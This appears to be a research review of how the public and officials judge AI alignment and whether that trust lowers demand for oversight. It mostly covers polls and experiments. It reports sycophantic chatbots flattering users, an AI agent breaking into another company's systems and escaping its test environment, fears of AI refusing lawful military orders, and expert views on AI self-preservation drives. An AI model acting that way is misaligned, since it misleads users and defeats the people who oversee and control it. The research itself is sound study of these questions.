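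People may be inconsistent. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that found users regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. The same person could dismiss the idea of a chatbot with bad aims as science fiction and still feel that their own chatbot wishes them well. Researchers could test whether attributing intentions to a chatbot affects how aligned it seems. They could explain to a random half of participants how language models learn, then ask everyone how closely a chatbot's choices would match their own.

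### Machines as impartial judges

People may expect a machine to be fair because it has no career, friends or grudges. Participants in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* gave a similar reason for favouring AI as a checker of moral compliance.

This expectation could make sycophancy more persuasive. Suppose someone is 60% sure that they were in the right in a dispute. They think an impartial judge would side with them 80% of the time if they were right and 40% of the time if they were wrong. If such a judge does side with them, Bayes' rule says that their confidence should rise to:

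(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 75%

But if the judge sides with everyone, the verdict carries no information and they should remain 60% sure. A user who mistakes a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial one will therefore become too confident, even if their reasoning is otherwise sound. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) takes a related approach, treating sycophancy as a sampling problem in which a user's beliefs affect which evidence they receive. Mistaking sycophancy for impartiality can also distort how aligned a chatbot seems. A chatbot's agreement on a moral question is good evidence of shared values only if it would have disagreed with someone who held the opposite view.

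In an experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues found that advice taking the reader's side had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser more objective. The researchers measured how objective people considered the adviser but did not assign this at random, so something else about these people may explain the result.

People also seem bad at noticing bias in their own favour. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" for the sycophantic chatbot about as often as for the critical one. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. On political subjects at least, people may call a chatbot impartial because it agrees with them.

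However, participants in the experiment with 801 people placed more moral trust in an adviser they believed was human. Cheng and colleagues told some of them that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of it. The human label raised moral trust by about 1.1 points on the scale from 0 to 7, more than the 0.7 points gained by taking the reader's side. If people do think machines are impartial, this did not make an AI seem as moral as a human adviser.

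### Developers' assurances

Companies' claims that their models are safe may also reassure users, but there is little evidence on this. Only about a third of people in the Global Dialogues trust AI companies, so such claims may have little effect. Few users are likely to read a long system card, so any reassurance would probably have to reach them through the news, advertising or the product itself.

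*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that users judge whether a system meets standards of safety and fairness partly by how transparent the information about it is. If so, a detailed safety report could reassure people even if its contents are worrying. In the paper's own experiment, 57 people assessed answers that a second AI model had rewritten to remove harmful content. Participants marked answers down for minor grammatical errors, so the quality of the writing can affect how people judge a safety measure. The experiment did not test how people respond to a developer's claims.

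### Whether the trust is partly earned

People may be right to think that an AI understands their values. Yun, Su and Wang tested this in *AI and My Values* (January 2026). Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had instructions to behave like a good friend. They sent it an average of 159 messages about work, family, hobbies and worries. Each person also completed a standard questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how well 57 statements about values, such as being wealthy or caring for nature, described them. An AI model then used the conversations to predict their answers.

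These predictions fell within one point of the person's own answer 63.6% of the time and matched it exactly 30.1% of the time. Even two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time and match 17% of the time. Predictions can also come close just because most people answer alike. About 75% of the predictions for the value of developing one's own ideas were within a point, but they scored only 0.01 on a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model evidently captured people's tendency to rate this value highly, but not which people rated it higher than others. Its highest score was 0.48, for humility.

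Participants also compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from their own answers and which from the AI's predictions. Five of the twenty preferred the AI's chart, whereas about half would be expected to if the two were equally good likenesses. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Some had good reasons for preferring the AI's chart. One realised that she had misread several questions that the AI had interpreted correctly, so a person's own answers are an imperfect benchmark.

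Other participants may have been too easily persuaded. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI predicted 2, only because the subject had never come up. He agreed with the AI after reading its explanation that he didn't really think about this. Yun and colleagues interpret this as a fluent explanation leading him to doubt his own view. They therefore warn that participants' judgments show how aligned the AI seemed but don't verify that it was aligned.

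By the end of the study, thirteen of the twenty participants thought that AI can understand human values, but only seven thought that it can have them. The difference matters because a system could understand what someone cares about and use this knowledge against them, a danger that Yun and colleagues call "weaponized empathy". The participants were all in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks, so these proportions are weak evidence about the wider public.

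People's trust in chatbots therefore seems partly justified. A month of conversation reveals something about a person's values, and leading models usually give the same verdict as most people on plain moral cases. Trust that rises because a chatbot takes the user's side is harder to defend, because siding with users might count as alignment only if they wanted nothing more than approval. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other quality they want from AI, yet participants in their own study placed less trust in the version that held most firmly to correct answers. They measured accuracy and trust in different tasks, so this result does not prove that people would knowingly choose the less truthful assistant.

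### What makes AI look less aligned

Mistakes that users can recognise reduce trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), some of the 100 participants used a model that answered factual questions falsely to fit what users seemed to believe. They relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end, while trust rose in the comparison group. In a personal dispute, people have no correct answer to check against, so they can mistake sycophancy for good judgment.

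A factual mistake may also make people think worse of an AI system's values, because people who think an AI is rational tend to think its values are good too. Dreyfuss and Raux found with their parenting chatbot that strange mistakes can do more harm than ordinary ones.

Familiarity may also reduce a chatbot's appeal. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation.

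Incidents in the news could have a similar effect on people who have never noticed a fault themselves. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a public backlash over its sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues point to reports linking sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide. One in seven people in the Global Dialogues said a friend had had reality-distorting experiences from using AI. People who hear such stories may still trust their own chatbot if they think only more vulnerable users are at risk. Americans already consider AI much riskier for society than for themselves.

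Distrust of companies does not seem to fully extend to their products, since more people trust chatbots than trust the firms behind them. Yun and colleagues found the same split among their twenty participants, of whom fourteen did not feel uneasy about an AI analysing their conversations, but seventeen worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

Scepticism about AI doesn't necessarily protect people from its influence. Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted advice less when they were told an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but the advice changed their view of the dispute just as much.

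## What policymakers believe about AI and its risks

Officials may misjudge AI's alignment too, and their mistakes could matter more because they write the rules. No published survey appears to have asked them directly whether today's AI systems are aligned with human values. Nobody appears to have given them He and colleagues' prediction task either, so it is unknown whether officials expect a chatbot to choose as they would. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about AI's risks and regulation, from experts whom officials listen to, and from what officials say and propose in public.

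Recent polls of legislators and their staff have mostly asked who should regulate AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March 2026 poll of 40 members of Ohio's legislature. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7% wanted the states to do it. Among Republicans, 28% preferred federal regulation, 40% preferred state regulation, and 8% wanted none. The percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 8% is probably two people. Most respondents used AI in their own work, and only 3% thought AI should be avoided. But liking AI is weak evidence of believing it is aligned, because a legislator may value a chatbot for saving time without having thought about its values.

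Polls in Washington also reveal little about whether policymakers think AI is aligned with human values. In a survey of congressional aides, 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules, and HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports almost no difference between the parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covered the same survey in February. That spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 11% of its respondents thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework. Respondents could make that forecast about Congress whether they think AI is badly misaligned or safe.

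In 2023, YouGov asked 108 British members of parliament (MPs) broader questions about AI for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI, according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that MPs' trust varied greatly with what the AI was for, which is a reason to doubt that one question could capture officials' trust in AI.

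### Concern about AI and support for regulating it

The most detailed survey of elected officials is now mainly of historical interest. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another 504 a year later. The officials served counties, municipalities and townships across the United States. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials for researchers, drew the samples at random, but those who responded may differ from those who did not.

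Most of these officials expected AI to do serious harm between 2025 and 2050. Across both years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation, 64% weaker data security and 59% more political polarisation. Just over half expected it to weaken American democracy. They also saw benefits, with 62% expecting more innovation.

These fears are little evidence of whether officials think AI is aligned. People can use AI that works as intended for surveillance, so an official could expect much more surveillance and still think that AI systems faithfully follow human aims. Many respondents also answered "don't know" when asked about AI's effect on international conflicts (26%), the chance of a war between great powers (24%), discrimination (21%) and inequality (20%). Just over half said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they did. Most thought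 their local government was unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years.

Even so, a growing majority agreed that the government should regulate AI:

| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All local officials | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |

A change in the party mix cannot explain the rise, because the 2023 sample had a slightly larger share of Republicans, which would have lowered overall support. Support rose by 25 percentage points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, although the researchers could not confirm with their statistical model that it had changed at different rates in the two parties.

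It is less clear why support rose. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of the specific harms and benefits that officials expected. But officials became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% negative. A year later, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative. ChatGPT may have made AI seem more urgent without changing what officials thought it would do. Officials may also have come to trust AI itself less, but nobody asked them about that.

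An earlier survey of state legislators came closer to asking how easily AI's problems can be solved. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices took part, a response rate of about 2%. Given two views to choose from, 73% of respondents chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks "are a major concern" and that innovators should take them more seriously. The other view was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and that these risks "will not be too difficult to address".

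An official who believed that AI already shared human values would probably have chosen the optimistic view, but so would one who thought AI was badly flawed and easy to fix. Each answer also combined two opinions, which made the choice awkward for anyone who expected little benefit and little risk. The finding that 96% supported managing AI carefully is even less informative, since hardly anyone would oppose that.

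AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom wanted softer oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of expanding the government's own expertise in AI. Among local officials, Hatz and colleagues also found that the parties expected mostly similar effects from AI but disagreed about policy.

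Officials in different parties have similar beliefs about AI's risks but want different amounts of regulation. Attitudes to government appear to explain more of that difference than beliefs about risk do. Perceived alignment could still matter within each party, where an official who trusts AI might want fewer rules than a colleague who does not. Neither survey measured perceived alignment, so neither can test this.

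The surveys of local officials ended in 2023, and no later survey appears to have continued the series. They therefore predate AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. The Ohio poll is more recent, but it asked a different question of a different and much smaller group, so its figures cannot extend the trend.

### Experiments on officials

Hatz and colleagues also tried to influence officials' beliefs. They asked a random half of the officials to think about children born in their community, some of whom might still be alive in 2100, before judging AI's overall effect up to that year. The prompt moved answers by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

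A much larger experiment measured what makes legislators pay attention. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. They randomly assigned each office one of these six versions, with roughly 1,200 offices per version. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. They then tracked whether offices clicked links to further material and whether they registered for or attended a webinar.

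Legislative offices engaged 28% more with expert information than with the background email, and 34% more with a story. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives a slightly lower figure of 30% for stories. Stories worked about as well as expert information, and ethics attracted as much interest as competition with China. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI legislation.

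These percentages are relative increases. If 5% of offices had engaged with the background email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to only 6.7%. More importantly, a click shows interest but not agreement. A legislator might open a story about a wrongful arrest because it seemed alarming or implausible, or because a constituent had complained about the police. In some offices, a staff member may have clicked instead of the legislator.

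Researchers could still send similar emails with different information about how aligned AI systems are, then survey the recipients about oversight. Getting enough responses would be hard, since only 2% responded to the questionnaire that Jacobson and colleagues sent after the email experiment. Splitting the 129 offices that responded into three equal groups would have left only 43 in each.

### Officials who work on national security

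The best recent evidence comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 111 American specialists in defence, intelligence, diplomacy and technology who had dealt with AI in their jobs. The survey ran between April and July 2026, and 87% of respondents worked or had worked for the US government. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, but judging by the published percentages, only about 16 had ever worked in Congress.

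Few respondents seem to have trusted AI unconditionally to behave well. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. A quarter put it at 15% or lower, and another quarter at 75% or higher. When asked whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was set up, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible.

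Some descriptions of these results are too strong. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the report's lead author says respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33%, so at least half thought it probably would not happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also write at one point that most respondents think the risk of catastrophe exceeds the level they consider acceptable. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above that level, which includes people whose estimate exactly matched it, such as someone who put the risk at 5% and considered 5% acceptable.

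Humans might lose control of AI without misalignment, by gradually handing over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back, even if each system did what its users wanted. This loss of control was among the top three threats for 39% of respondents, while 72% named deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. The American public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself.

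The sample was probably more worried than officials in general. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, invited 350 people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people with a strong interest in AI risk were more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk, supported the project. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, whereas most of the local officials had felt unprepared to make decisions about AI.

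Respondents' written answers suggest how officials outside this circle might come to overestimate alignment. Many said that the government lacks the technical expertise to evaluate AI systems and therefore relies on the companies that sell them. One warned that policymakers could become too dependent on industry claims. If so, a developer's favourable safety report could strongly influence them. But several respondents scorned the industry's promises, so relying on companies for information does not always mean believing them.

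The survey closed just before OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Other developers and Britain's AI Security Institute reported incidents in the following weeks. A model that breaks out of its test environment is more direct evidence of misalignment than anything the respondents had been asked to imagine. Surveying the same people again with the same questions would show whether these incidents changed their minds.

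### The experts officials listen to

Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators to rank seven possible sources of advice on AI policy, including academics, companies, advocacy groups and the public. For social and ethical questions, academics came second on average in both parties. For AI policy in general, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, by a full standard deviation.

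The experts themselves disagree about what kind of thing AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a different group of 111 people. They were AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, not policymakers. Two-thirds were academics, and about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

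| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Claims of catastrophic risk are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
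| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". The last two statements belong to the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". An official advised only by someone with the tool view might conclude that misalignment is hardly possible.

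But the two camps overlap. Since 43% of the experts thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a danger can be real but exaggerated. The differences between professions are also uncertain, because the survey included only about 10 safety researchers and 18 people from industry. Most of these statements concern future AI, not today's chatbots.

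Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think that people can always turn an AI off, but the correlation was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in that belief. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI choose to study its dangers.

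Field also tested whether a short text could change respondents' views, by randomly giving them one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts had a clear effect, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Still, if a short text does little to change experts' views, a single briefing may do little to change the views of officials who already hold firm ones.

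### What speeches and bills reveal

Officials say a lot about AI in public, but partly to persuade, bargain and win votes. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim studies more than 600 AI bills from US states and treats them as "strategic texts" shaped partly by procedure and party coalitions. A bill shows what its sponsors thought worth proposing and, in its final version, what enough of their colleagues would accept.

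Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters told a committee that such programs could introduce racial discrimination, but opponents called the danger speculative. The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasised transparency, and the legislature unanimously passed a version that only gave the public access to information about the software. The final law does not reveal its supporters' concern about bias, which is a question about whose values a system serves. The unanimous vote also does not mean that the legislators agreed about the software.

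Bills from 2026 are just as hard to interpret. Early that year, contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over the use of AI for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In the following months, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, members of Congress introduced several bills to write limits like Anthropic's into law. The sponsors may distrust AI. But they may equally think that the model is reliable, and trust the company's restrictions to keep the military from misusing it.

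Official statements also give an institution's position, whatever the speaker personally thinks. In February 2026, the British technology minister Kanishka Narayan answered a parliamentary question on the government's behalf about whether the country's AI regulation was adequate. The reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that "the UK believes" most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. This policy is also compatible with any view of alignment, because it concerns where regulators should act.

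An official's preference for fewer restrictions on AI is poor evidence that the official thinks AI is safe. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a military document, alignment may mean doing what commanders intend more than matching human values in general. On either reading, the Pentagon accepts that alignment is imperfect and justifies speed by treating delay as the greater danger.

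Officials may also disagree about whose values AI should follow. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes a 2026 meeting of House members with AI executives and academics. One fear raised there was that a model might keep military forces from taking lethal action because of its own conclusion about "moral" behaviour. Someone with that fear could want tighter control over AI because its scruples resemble those of ordinary people.

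## Whether belief in alignment lowers support for oversight

If believing that AI is aligned lowers support for oversight, it does not lower it by much. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed the idea. The remaining question is whether more people would want oversight, or want it more strongly, if they thought AI was less aligned.

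### How much oversight the public wants

Some of this support must have come from outside the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. A quarter of respondents were not so concerned or not concerned at all, and only 14% did not back the standards. Even if everyone in that 14% was unconcerned, another 11% of respondents, or 44% of the unconcerned, must have supported the standards. By the same arithmetic, at least four in ten of the 24% who had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies still wanted independent standards for the companies. These are minimums, and the real figures are probably higher.

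Other polls from the same period had similar results. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. The parties differed more on the speed of AI development, which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought was too fast.

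People can want AI under human control, however, without agreeing on who should keep it there. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest score and 78% gave at least a six.

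They then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a partnership of several countries or one between government and business. The US government and private firms each had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion, but some may have distrusted every option. The question was also about who should run advanced AI, not who should inspect it, so someone who wanted companies to build AI and a public agency to test it had no way to say so. Still, the answers suggest that many people want oversight without having an overseer in mind, which could make their support less firm when they are presented with a specific proposal.

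### How wording affects support

Support also depends on what a poll offers as the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who often had to choose between two policies. The institute describes its research as independent, but its report makes a case for binding oversight, beginning with the title. Its results are most useful for comparing questions with one another:

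| Proposed ban | Alternative offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

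Support for a ban on more powerful AI was three times as high when the only other choice was no regulation as when rules were an option. This difference could arise without anyone changing their mind about AI, because many voters seem to prefer rules to a ban and a ban to no regulation. The data-centre questions are a particularly clean comparison because the ban had identical wording in both.

The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. This range is a poor measure of the effect of wording, because the questions described different policies. Testing the most capable models for threats to national security had 59% support, while 78% preferred mandatory standards, including protection against AI-made biological weapons, to leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The difference was smaller between two questions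 about roughly the same policy. A formal review before release had 65% support as a single proposal, and 68% preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a lighter approach.

Questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement tend to produce high levels of agreement. In the institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Yet only 21% wanted a temporary ban on more powerful AI when they could choose mandatory standards instead. Citing the first result as support for a halt would mislead readers about what these voters prefer.

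Quinnipiac found even higher support for standards with a question that mentioned they could slow development, so the majority does not depend on the institute's choice of questions. The majority also remains when a question mentions competition with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that registered voters in February 2026 generally preferred rules even when the question said the United States might lose its lead.

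The wording of a poll question can easily change support for oversight by more than any plausible effect of perceived alignment. A five-point fall in support between two polls would therefore be no evidence that people had come to trust AI more, unless both polls asked the same question in the same way.

### What people who trust AI want

Few surveys have measured trust in AI alongside views on policy. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, did this with the 2023 AIMS survey. They averaged respondents' trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI into one score. They also calculated support for two kinds of policy. One was slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation. The other was banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. These are the correlations:

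| Belief | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to do harm | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Trust in AI | −0.46 | −0.38 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.26 |
| Trust in governments' part in AI | −0.28 | −0.20 |

People who trusted AI more were less supportive of slowing it down (r = −0.46), and trust accounted for about 21% of the variation in support. Average support was 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 4.07, which is almost neutral rather than in favor of speeding AI up.

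These results are the best evidence for the claim that belief in alignment weakens demand for oversight, but they measure both only indirectly. People can trust a chatbot because it is accurate, or a game-playing program because it can do no harm, whether or not they think it is aligned. Slowing or banning AI also differs from overseeing it, since someone who thinks AI shares human values has little reason to ban it but may still want a regulator to test each new model.

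In the same survey, Pauketat and colleagues similarly found that people who saw more of a mind in language models were less cautious about AI and felt less threatened by it. The survey again measured caution by support for bans, this time on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Two of these three bans are about altering people, so support for them is weak evidence of whether someone wants outside checks on a chatbot. The index of mind also doesn't measure perceived alignment.

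The link with trust looks weaker when researchers ask about regulation in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who thought AI was very risky, and people who knew more about it, were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. Trust in technology firms, trust in government and political ideology made no statistically significant difference.

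Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gap was wider among people who saw AI as risky, expected its effects on society to be unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. When people rated proposals one by one, even proposals with the less popular features scored above the middle of the scale. People who worry less about AI therefore seem to prefer a different kind of regulation to no regulation.

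The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. Bullock and colleagues asked Americans about slowing and banning AI, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries whether AI needs rules. Lundgren and Tallberg reported the effect of trust in AI firms, but not of trust in AI systems. Perceived risk predicted policy views in both studies.

Enthusiasm for AI can also go with support for rules. Johns Hopkins University found in 2026 that people who use AI daily or feel positive about it also want regulation. In a 2023 study of collective dialogues, a form of structured group discussion, 87% of people who were excited about AI backed a proposed policy, compared with 54% of those who were concerned, apparently reversing the expected pattern. But the policy governed how an AI should give medical advice, so backing it could be a way of supporting that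 use of AI, and people who wanted no medical advice from an AI had good reason to reject it.

The AI Policy Institute's results by age fit the claim better. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Only half of the younger group preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. But young and old people differ in many other ways, including how they feel about rules in general.

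### Why correlations cannot settle the question

Even a perfect correlation between trusting AI and opposing a regulator would not show that trust causes the opposition. People who dislike government interference may prefer to believe that AI is safe because that belief makes their politics easier to defend. In that case, their view of regulation would be shaping their view of AI.

Oversight can also create trust, as inspections may do for airline passengers. Someone who thinks a competent agency already tests chatbots has a reason to believe they are aligned, and may support the agency for the same reason. Trust and support for oversight would then rise together, which could hide a tendency for trust to reduce support.

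Some people may be more trusting than others, which can make simple correlations misleading. In the AIMS survey, trust in AI correlated with trust in AI companies (0.67) and with trust in governments' role in AI (0.62). People who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI. But after Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust in AI and in companies, age, and other characteristics, they were slightly more supportive. The original correlation arose largely because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI.

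Attitudes to risk could have a similar effect. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that Americans who are more willing to take risks are more likely to support developing AI. They might also see less need for safety rules, whatever they think of AI's values. Politics is another possible shared cause, though the evidence conflicts. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analyses a 2023 German survey, found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political leanings and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate. Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of ideology across the seven countries they studied.

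After adjusting for other differences between people, Bullock and colleagues found that support for slowing AI was 0.37 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI. When they also adjusted for how much risk people saw in AI, the figure fell to 0.18. That is too low if trust makes people see less danger, because it leaves out that part of trust's effect, but 0.37 is too high if people distrust AI because they already fear it. The survey asked everyone only once, so it can't show whether trust or fear came first. Bullock and colleagues call for experiments to find out.

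High support also makes an effect harder to detect. When 86% already want safety standards, persuading people that AI is less aligned could add at most 14 points, and some of the remaining people probably oppose regulation on principle. Counting supporters also misses changes in how strongly they feel. In the RAND survey, someone whose rating of oversight fell from ten to six would still count toward the 78%.

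In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026, in which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The share who agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The study is weak evidence that such talks persuade people, because the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares helped write the study. But it does show that counting supporters can miss a change in how strongly people agree when nearly everyone agrees from the start.

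### Experiments that give people information

Survey experiments avoid these problems, and several have tested the effect of information about AI's risks.

The largest set of experiments comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

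The researchers tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout, and the headlines did not consistently reduce that concern.

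This result shows that a few headlines can change beliefs about danger, but not that those beliefs change policy views. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI policy in the second experiment, but the main text of their article reports only beliefs about risks and benefits. Their data are public, so other researchers could examine the policy answers. Participants gave their views in the same survey that showed them the headlines, and the article reports no follow-up.

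*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, describes an experiment for a master's degree at Oxford in which 1,200 Americans either read one of three articles or were in a comparison group. All three articles explained that powerful future AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or if it got out of control through misalignment. One was frightening, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope. Participants then said whether they would support a federal agency for AI, similar to the one that approves drugs.

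All three articles raised support for the agency, the hopeful one most, though the differences between them were not statistically significant. If reassurance weakened demand for oversight, the hopeful article should have raised support less than the frightening one. It may have been effective because readers found it more credible and came to think regulation would work.

Results were different for a six-month pause in some AI development. The frightening article increased support for a pause the most, and people who felt more hopeful were less supportive. This fits the AIMS survey, in which people who trusted AI were less willing to slow or ban it. Reassurance may reduce support for stopping AI without reducing support for inspecting it. But even the hopeful article told readers that AI could cause a catastrophe, so nobody in the experiment read that AI was already well aligned. The articles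 also combined misuse with misalignment, and either could have produced the effect. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

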